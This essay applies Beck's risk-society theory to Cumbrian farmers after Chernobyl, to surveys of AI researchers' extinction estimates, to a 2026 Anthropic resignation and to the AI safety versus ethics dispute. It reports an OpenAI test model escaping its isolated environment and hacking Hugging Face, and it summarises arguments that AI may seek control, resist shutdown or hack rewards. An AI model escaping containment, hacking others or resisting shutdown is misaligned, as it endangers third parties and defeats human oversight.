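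Few farmers voiced their suspicions in public. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne describes a farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield and helped on the farm. Blaming the plant would have set him against family and neighbors, but farmers from further away, whose opinion he also valued, did blame it. He was aware of the contradiction and lived with it. Another farmer said nobody argues with a doctor about an injection. In Wynne's view, an opinion survey would have recorded many such people as "don't knows".

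### Wynne's objection to Beck

Wynne developed the argument in "May the Sheep Safely Graze?", a chapter in *Risk, environment and modernity* (1996), which he edited with Scott Lash and Bronislaw Szerszynski. He objects that Beck and Giddens attend almost entirely to expert knowledge and assume that people trusted experts until the experts began to contradict one another in public. Wynne holds that people had depended on experts without necessarily trusting them, and had kept their doubts to themselves because they saw no alternative. On this view, the 1986 crisis only brought out an ambivalence that the farmers already felt towards the authorities.

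Wynne also disagrees with Beck and Giddens about the cause of distrust. They think that people respond to real dangers that modern institutions created and cannot control. In Times Higher Education's *Patronising Joe Public*, Wynne replies that people can rarely observe these dangers, but they do experience a growing dependence on institutions whose experts will not admit ignorance or lack of control. Szerszynski, in *Risk and Trust*, adds that for Wynne lay judgments also concern the threat this dependence poses to people's sense of who they are.

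Beck writes that public criticism and disquiet "derive essentially from the dialectic of expertise and counter-expertise". The Cumbrian case contradicts this, because for at least the first year scientists agreed almost unanimously that Sellafield was not to blame, and many farmers still did not believe them. But Beck also describes parents whose children suffered from pseudo-croup, a swelling of the airways that left the children gasping at night. These parents formed more than 100 groups across West Germany and became "small, private alternative experts". They found that the legal limit for sulfur dioxide was twice the level at which studies had found the illness surprisingly common. They also discovered that officials averaged readings from polluted districts with those from leafy suburbs.

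The two passages are compatible, because parents can notice an illness themselves and still need science to make officials accept its cause. But Beck's parents become experts by using scientists' measurements. He has no example like the farmers' knowledge of grass, fences and prices, which did not come from environmental science. He mentions older lay knowledge only as something scientists drove people from long ago, as if from their "hunting grounds". In Cumbria such knowledge had survived, and officials needed it to manage a danger that only instruments could detect.

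In other respects the case supports Beck. The farmers could not detect caesium without scientists, and their correct warning about the bentonite trial had no effect. Wynne's evidence that the farmers' doubt was long-standing is weaker than his evidence for what they knew. He interviewed them after Chernobyl, when they may have remembered their earlier opinions as more skeptical than they had been. Scientists and campaigners had been arguing in public about Sellafield for years, especially about childhood leukemia nearby, and the farmers mentioned that dispute. Some of their doubt may therefore have come from disputes among experts.

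### How far lay competence extends

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) argue that the hill farmers were specialists without certificates rather than lay people, so Wynne's case was a meeting between two groups of experts. They accept that officials had wrongly excluded people like the farmers, but worry that scholars had stopped asking how far participation in technical decisions should extend. They think Beck and Giddens also leave this question open.

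In their account, experience alone does not make someone an expert. A person may have decades of experience of lying in bed in the morning, for example, but anyone can do that without practice. They distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to add to the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to discuss the work intelligently with those who do it. The farmers could contribute to knowledge of hill sheep but could not discuss radiation science with the scientists. Combining the two bodies of knowledge requires only one side to have interactional expertise. The scientists could have learned from the farmers, or an intermediary, perhaps a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, could have translated between them.

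Collins and Evans separate expertise from the rights of people with a stake in the outcome. They imagine London financiers buying the farms just before Chernobyl and keeping the farmers as managers. The financiers would gain the owners' right to a say, but only the farmers would have the knowledge of sheep.

The two sociologists also describe a case where they want the public less involved. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented the crash to television viewers as proof of safety. Other experts pointed out that the organizers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond it. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and the rails could have pierced the flask. Viewers could not have known that these details mattered, although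 many apparently found the chairman unconvincing. The example counts against letting an audience judge a test, but it fits Beck's claim that lay critics of technology need scientists on their side.

### AIDS activists who learned the science

The sociologist Steven Epstein studied American AIDS activists of the 1980s and 1990s, some of whom learned to speak for themselves. Researchers in drug trials gave some patients a placebo and often barred participants from taking other medicines. Patients who feared they would soon die had strong reasons to break these rules. Some had their pills analyzed, and some shared them. If every patient on the drug pools pills with a patient on the placebo, both groups receive half a dose, and the trial will show no difference even if the drug works.

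Activists knew how patients behaved, much as the farmers knew how sheep behaved. They also studied virology and the statistics of trials, so they could present the problem as a flaw in the research design as well as an injustice to the dying. Researchers eventually gave activists seats on the committees that planned trials and relaxed some of the rules about other medicines. Collins and Evans stress that scientists let the activists in only after they had learned the field's language. They mention the possible objection that the activists had by then taken on the manner, and perhaps the opinions, of scientists. Topçu found a similar problem among the French critics who measured radioactivity. Epstein also described a new divide within the movement between activists who had mastered the science and those who had not.

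### Durant's criticism and Wynne's reply

In 2008 Darrin Durant, a scholar of science and technology, published a critical review of Wynne's work. According to Wynne's reply, Durant argued that Wynne had broken down one barrier between experts and the public only to put up another, by portraying lay people as endlessly reflexive and experts as incapable of reflexivity. "Reflexive" here describes a capacity, whereas in Beck's "reflexive scientization" it describes a historical stage. In Wynne (1993), *Public uptake of science*, reflexivity means systematically examining the prior commitments that frame a piece of knowledge.

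Wynne answered that he had never thought the difference innate. He wrote that reflexivity is inversely proportional to power, because farmers who depend on others' decisions have to think about their own position, while officials can pass their contradictions on to others. He presented this as a general law without comparing cases in which power varied and other conditions stayed the same. One apparent exception is Ernst Albrecht, who had the power to license the Gorleben plant but still accepted his critics' point about the fuel stores. Wynne had already suggested in 1992 that criticism and insecurity may be what lead any group to examine itself, so he could reply that a large demonstration had made Albrecht less secure.

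Wynne used the same article to answer Collins and Evans. He thought they had mistaken a dispute about what matters for one about who knows more. Someone has to choose the questions scientists answer, and officials often present that choice as part of the science. In Cumbria, officials asked when the caesium would fall below the limit, while farmers asked whether their flocks would survive until then. Wynne is right that better data on caesium could not have settled which question mattered more. But the farmers' warning about valley grass was a factual claim, and Collins and Evans better explain why officials should have listened to it.

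### Local facts, trust and the science itself

Local people may know some facts about a place better than any scientist, but only where they have the relevant experience. Living near a peat bog does not teach anyone how caesium behaves in it. Others can often check local knowledge, as happened by accident in the bentonite trial. Krick (2025), in *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge*, proposes asking whether a claim is relevant and specialized, and whether the speaker is competent and impartial. Since people are rarely impartial about their own livelihoods, she suggests consulting many people with different interests so that their biases offset one another. In Cumbria, officials could have consulted both the hill farmers and the lowland farmers who profited from the marked lambs.

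Citizens need no special experience to judge values, such as how much risk or loss is acceptable. Judging whom to trust is different, because people can get it wrong. The farmers had good grounds for distrust, since officials had given them false assurances and would not admit the mistakes. But a reason to distrust officials, such as their secrecy in 1957, was not evidence of where the caesium in a lamb came from in 1986. Collins and Evans give the example of British parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an alleged link with autism that almost no scientist accepted.

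To compare isotope ratios or criticize the design of a drug trial, people have to learn the science. The AIDS activists showed that people can do this without a degree, but few have the time or such an urgent reason. Others can recruit someone who already knows the field, as the lawyers at Wyhl did. Collins and Evans hold scientists to the same standard, giving them no more claim than other citizens to be heard as experts on subjects outside their specialty.

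## AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and their estimates range from almost zero to 99 percent. The scientists who argued about the radiation dose near the planned Wyhl reactor could check each factor in the chain from the chimney to the crops. AI researchers cannot check their estimates this way, because nothing like human extinction has happened before and they disagree about the steps that would lead to it. Collins and Evans gave scientists no special standing outside their specialty, and few people, if any, specialize in forecasting human extinction.

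Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". Estimates depend a good deal on how the question is worded and who is asked.

### The statement and the survey of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) puts the number of signatories at over 350 experts and public figures. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so researchers who put the risk at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both sign it.

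That autumn AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers for probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered 50 dollars for taking part. Of those who received the invitation, 2,778 researchers, or 15 percent, answered. Nearly all of them estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to outdo human workers at every task. Each also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction, assigned at random.

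| Chance that respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

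The median answer, that of the person in the middle, was 5 percent, and newspapers reported it as researchers seeing a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The mean for the same question was three times as high because a minority gave very high numbers. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The answers to the second and third questions in the table were inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, as it had been in the previous survey in 2022. Respondents may have found the danger easier to believe when the question included a cause. Their answers about dates were much more inconsistent. Together, the researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would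 outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, so far as they know, AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that no one should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. They also mention an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who gave the tiny estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that the experiment explains her results, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably type 0 or 1 percent rather than 5.

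AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace said the results were "coming soon". In 2026 other researchers were still comparing their findings with those from 2023.

### Why Thomas Dietterich declined to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and the organizers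 had not asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions specified no mechanism for extinction.

The objection about assumptions applies to the first question in the table. The three direct questions contain no such assumption, and their medians are as high or higher, although respondents reached them later and may still have had the earlier assumption in mind. Van Erven's complaint is justified for the second and fourth questions, but the third names a vague mechanism, and it drew the highest estimates.

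Grace answered that people ought to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that at least one survey should ask them. She argued that even rough guesses could refute the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and that governments are guessing about a technology's dangers anyway when they decide how fast to let it develop.

She also had to address the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts also found that the median was 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that a group of especially worried researchers did not produce the result. It can't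 show how the 85 percent who did not take part would have answered, and people who refuse on principle, as Dietterich did, may differ from those who are merely busy. In 2024 the organizers let people explain why they were declining. Of the 12 who did, two objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

Critics also pointed out that some of the funding came from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the greatest threats to humanity. Grace replied that such funding was easy to find, so she had no reason to please anyone, and that much of it was used to pay respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defense of how the survey was conducted, but Beck's claim about sponsors concerned an earlier stage, when researchers choose what to study. A group whose funders worried mainly about discrimination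 would probably not have asked three versions of a question about extinction.

### Other people, other numbers

The organizers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

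In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety, a research community mainly concerned with catastrophe and loss of control over advanced AI, answered a survey before a conference on threats to humanity's survival. The organizers published the answers of the 59 who consented. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover all causes. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but said that disempowerment might not be bad. People who had concluded that the danger was small would seldom have entered this field or been invited, so the survey mainly shows how much committed specialists disagree.

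People who forecast as a hobby give lower estimates. On the website Metaculus, users predict events and are scored for accuracy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 their average forecast was a 5 percent chance that humanity would die out or nearly die out by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Good scores on elections or product launches are some evidence of judgment, but forecasts of human extinction can't be scored in the same way.

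### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who work in science and technology studies at University College London, objected in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts had treated researchers as if they had special access to the future. They thought that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied scientists' views are. In June and July 2024 they invited almost 100,000 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey and obtained 4,260 usable responses, about 4 percent of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who began the questionnaire.

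One question in the survey was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4 percent, or about 126 people, gave an answer the team classed as existential risk.

That small share depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Separate categories covered worries about keeping AI in line with human values or under human control (4 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent). Adding these four to the first category gives at most 12 percent, since the team could assign an answer to several categories. That is slightly more than the share for malicious use, but not all of these fears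 are about extinction.

Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, asks in an article for a wider audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answers that the survey "suggests not". This goes too far, because respondents could name only one worry, and a person's second-greatest worry may still be serious.

An example with 100 imaginary researchers shows how both surveys can be right. Forty of them put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, 15 at 5 percent, 20 at 10 percent, 15 at 30 percent and 10 at 80 percent. The median is 5 percent, and the mean is just under 16 percent, close to what AI Impacts found. The same people are then asked for the one thing that worries them most. Many who fear extinction also expect AI to spread lies and eliminate jobs, and they consider those harms certain or already see them happening. If three of the ten most alarmed name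 extinction and nobody else does, only 3 percent mention it unprompted, though nobody has changed an opinion. Among the 97 who named something else, 42 still think the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent.

The two questions therefore measure different things, and the answer to one does not settle the other. A reader who hears only one figure may be misled into thinking that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, if the figure is 5 percent, or that they dismiss it, if the figure is 3 percent.

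Part of the difficulty is that a single percentage can express several states of mind. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you can reasonably say one in six, counting only the star you know about. If they ask whether a star could come up, you may say four in six, counting the sides that might have one. The more you know about the die, the closer the two answers get. Most of the relevant facts about AI are still unknown, so the two answers can differ widely. Beck had drawn a similar distinction between what will happen and what could.

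The London team and AI Impacts are also a mild example of what Beck called the feudalization of science. Each group chose a question that suited its view of what matters. AI Impacts, funded by people who fear extinction, found that many researchers take it seriously. The London team had criticized the AI safety community for putting speculative dangers ahead of present ones, and found that few researchers put extinction first. Both surveys seem to have been carried out properly, and the groups did not simply find what they expected. The London researchers had predicted a wide gap between AI researchers and the public, but found their views on risks to be close.

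### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Although they agree about how the technology works, they disagree about what its consequences will be.

Hinton argues that more control would help an AI system reach almost any goal, so it may seek control even if no one intended it to. He adds that many copies of a program can pool what each has learned, which human brains can't do, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio worries most about AI that acts on its own over long periods. He argues that nobody knows how to guarantee that such systems will pursue the goals their makers intended, and that competition tempts companies to deploy them anyway. Since the harm could be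 irreversible, he thinks even a small probability justifies strong precautions.

LeCun replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thinks people have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and that machines will have only the drives engineers give them. He considers language models too limited to lead to superhuman intelligence, and expects engineers to make later designs safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him with a probability below 0.01 percent, under the heading "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the opposite extreme, with an estimate of 99 percent reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

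Much of this dispute is about whether dangerous goals can arise in training without anyone choosing them, and whether engineers can learn from their mistakes before one causes human extinction. Aircraft designers could study the wreckage after a crash, but if Hinton and Bengio are right, nobody would survive the worst AI failure to learn from it.

Beck expected scientists to argue in public, often across disciplines. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun argue as publicly as he predicted, but they come from the same small discipline and helped create the technology they are arguing about.

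### Whether more knowledge brings agreement

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find out why they disagree. He found two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool, think people can always switch it off, and consider talk of catastrophe exaggerated. Experts in the second expect future AI to be an uncontrollable agent that develops drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

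Field also asked respondents how well they knew terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Hinton's first argument rests on this idea. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew less about AI safety also tended to worry less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

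Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the links he found were weak. The strongest correlation between familiarity with a term and a belief was about 0.3, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their beliefs could explain their familiarity with the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short text, which in most cases warned about the dangers of technology.

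His suggestion resembles the experts' view of the public as beginners, which Beck criticized, except that here the supposed beginners are professional AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, had already tested a similar idea in spring 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by effective altruists and by the funder, Open Philanthropy. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two were specialists.

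Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

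The groups also found no near-term event that would settle their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI had acquired dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organizers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5 percent on average, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20.

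Forecasts of AI progress explained little of the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a broader set of disasters over 1,000 years, including a collapse in population or well-being, with the concerned group at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent.

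Their disagreement rested on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is difficult. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also readier to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. No measurement can settle in advance which approach is right, because the groups disagree about which past events AI resembles. The project included only 22 people, in groups chosen for their disagreement, so it provides little evidence about experts in general. But it is strong evidence against the view that the two groups disagree because they don't know each other's arguments.

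The participants also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger, which makes an extinction estimate unlike a reactor calculation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes writers of AI scenarios for describing societies that slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could set off conflicts and change how AI develops. An alarming forecast may thus help prevent what it predicts. Two researchers who agree completely about the technology can give different estimates because one has more confidence in governments.

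### The resignation at Anthropic

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that an AI model OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September that the time called for "extreme caution".

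On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

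Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. He then explained that he considered the risk from current models low and feared the consequences of AI that builds better AI.

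Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the same number in the AI Impacts survey because he was referring to everyone dying within ten years. The survey respondents could also count permanent disempowerment, and most were given no time limit.

Other employees supported him, which set his resignation apart from earlier ones at AI companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was giving his own view, without figures, and people who don't share the concern may be less likely to join Anthropic or to rise there. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not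 Yet Have A Plan'*, Marks also said that present methods can only nudge AI towards better behavior, and that the industry's tentative plan is to build AI that can align its successors.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing", because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports her remark along with Coxon's denial that the fear was a stunt. He said that executives tone down in public what they admit in private. Hall's suspicion is reasonable, since a product powerful enough to end the world must also seem valuable. But it doesn't explain Coxon's warning well, because he had just left the company and was accusing it of recklessness. Nor does it explain Hubinger's admission that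 there was no plan, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

Official statements were calmer. In August Anthropic had rated the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through automated research as low, though it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". The company declined to comment on its employees' posts.

Coxon concluded that no company could develop such AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, however earnest its safety work. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes him on a possible "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He thought incidents like the July hack made agreement among American companies more realistic, but doubted that it would come in time to prevent a global race. Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), a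 Greek news report, describes his resignation amid pressure for a slowdown from leading researchers and executives.

### An alarm from the builders

The warnings of 2026 came from people who build the technology, which does not fit Beck's fifth prediction, that scientists recognize a danger only when outsiders force them to. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median researcher already gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, though no mass movement had pressed researchers on the question. Hubinger also publicly admitted that he did not know how to prevent the greatest harm imaginable, although Beck expected experts to feel more pressure to appear infallible as the possible harm grew.

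Some of the concern came from outside the discipline. Philosophers and independent writers had worked out much of the argument about uncontrollable AI, and Field's respondents were mostly unfamiliar with its terms as late as 2024. AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers about the risk, was funded by people who were already worried about it. The concern thus spread from a small neighboring community to the laboratories, much as researchers from other fields had confronted the chemists over their insecticide. But these outsiders were also specialists of a kind, and many soon worked at the AI companies. The public criticism and social movements Beck had in mind played little part.

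But recognition also requires the leading people in a field to act on the danger, and the builders had done much less of this. Pachocki called for extreme caution while his company kept releasing models, and Anthropic stayed in the race that its own staff described. Coxon and Marks attributed this to competition. A company that stops alone loses its place to a rival that may be less careful, so even managers convinced of the danger have a reason to continue. Beck's chemists and toxicologists resisted outside pressure because they would lose money and standing by admitting a mistake. The 1,300 employees who signed the July letter admitted the danger and asked for outside pressure because they did not expect their employers to slow down without it.

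## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Many of the researchers who warn about AI also criticize each other. AI safety researchers fear catastrophe above all, whereas AI ethics researchers worry mainly about present harms such as discrimination, exploitation and concentrated power. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said that a few months earlier he had thought the two names meant much the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

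AI's critics disagree about which danger deserves attention. German opponents of nuclear power, by contrast, quarreled over tactics, such as blockading waste transports, but agreed that the reactors were the danger. The nuclear dispute followed the pattern Beck expected, in which critics take on the official experts.

### Where the two communities came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a machine far more capable than people would do if its goals differed from ours. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by six researchers, turned such worries into a program for engineers. One of its five problems was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Two of the six researchers, Dario Amodei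 and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. The effective altruism movement also shaped the field.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. Its researchers mostly study systems already in use and the people they affect. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

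AI safety and AI ethics researchers rely on different evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru could count errors that had already happened. Safety researchers can provoke misbehavior in the laboratory, but the harm they fear most has never occurred, so they have to argue from small failures to large ones. When a system treats people badly, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served.

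The opponents of nuclear power whom Beck described asked both how bad the worst accident could be and who would bear the harm. In AI, these questions mostly belong to separate communities. Safety researchers argue, as those opponents did, that even a small probability of ruin is too large. Ethics researchers object, as Beck did with lead and the two apples, that an average hides who gets hurt.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

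In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. With two linguists from outside Google, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from more training text than anyone can check, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning.

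Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, said it left out relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation. She says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of breaking its security rules, and the paper appeared the next month. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, a 2023 news report, describes all four writers as "pushed out of Google", but only Gebru and Mitchell had worked there.

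Beck thought a discipline would lose control of its mistakes once researchers who owed it no loyalty examined its products. Google had hired such researchers itself, so it could also end their employment. At the end of 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The Öko-Institut had a similar origin in 1977, when its founders decided that research should not be left to industry and the state.

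### The pause letter and the reply

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute reports 31,810 signatures. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some of the early ones were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

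The letter mentioned propaganda and the loss of jobs, but went on to warn of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and, last, of the loss of control over civilization. The first work it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring present harm.

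On 31 March the four writers replied in a joint statement on the institute's website (DAIR, 2023). They listed harms the letter had left out, beginning with the exploitation of workers and the theft of data for products that enrich a few companies. They welcomed some of its proposals, such as watermarks that identify machine-made images and text. But they thought fear of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They blamed this fear on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most heavily in today's decisions.

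The two letters also differed over who should decide. The pause letter's signatories wanted AI experts to write safety rules and independent outsiders to audit them. Gebru and her colleagues did not want to leave the matter to academics who depended on Silicon Valley money. They wanted gig workers, artists, immigrants under automated border surveillance, and workers traumatized by filtering AI output to have a say. Beck had made a similar case for people exposed to pollution. But the four writers were specialists speaking for these groups, which did not sign the reply.

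### Who pays

The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about 3.5 million euros. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given 336 million dollars to AI safety research, according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Governments and AI companies also fund such research, and several of the best-known safety researchers work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

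Ethics researchers get funding from universities, charitable foundations and, as Gebru and Mitchell once did, technology companies. DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. That sum is not fairly comparable with Open Philanthropy's total for a whole field, because it is the starting money of a single institute. Without a figure for all spending on AI ethics, the size of the gap is uncertain.

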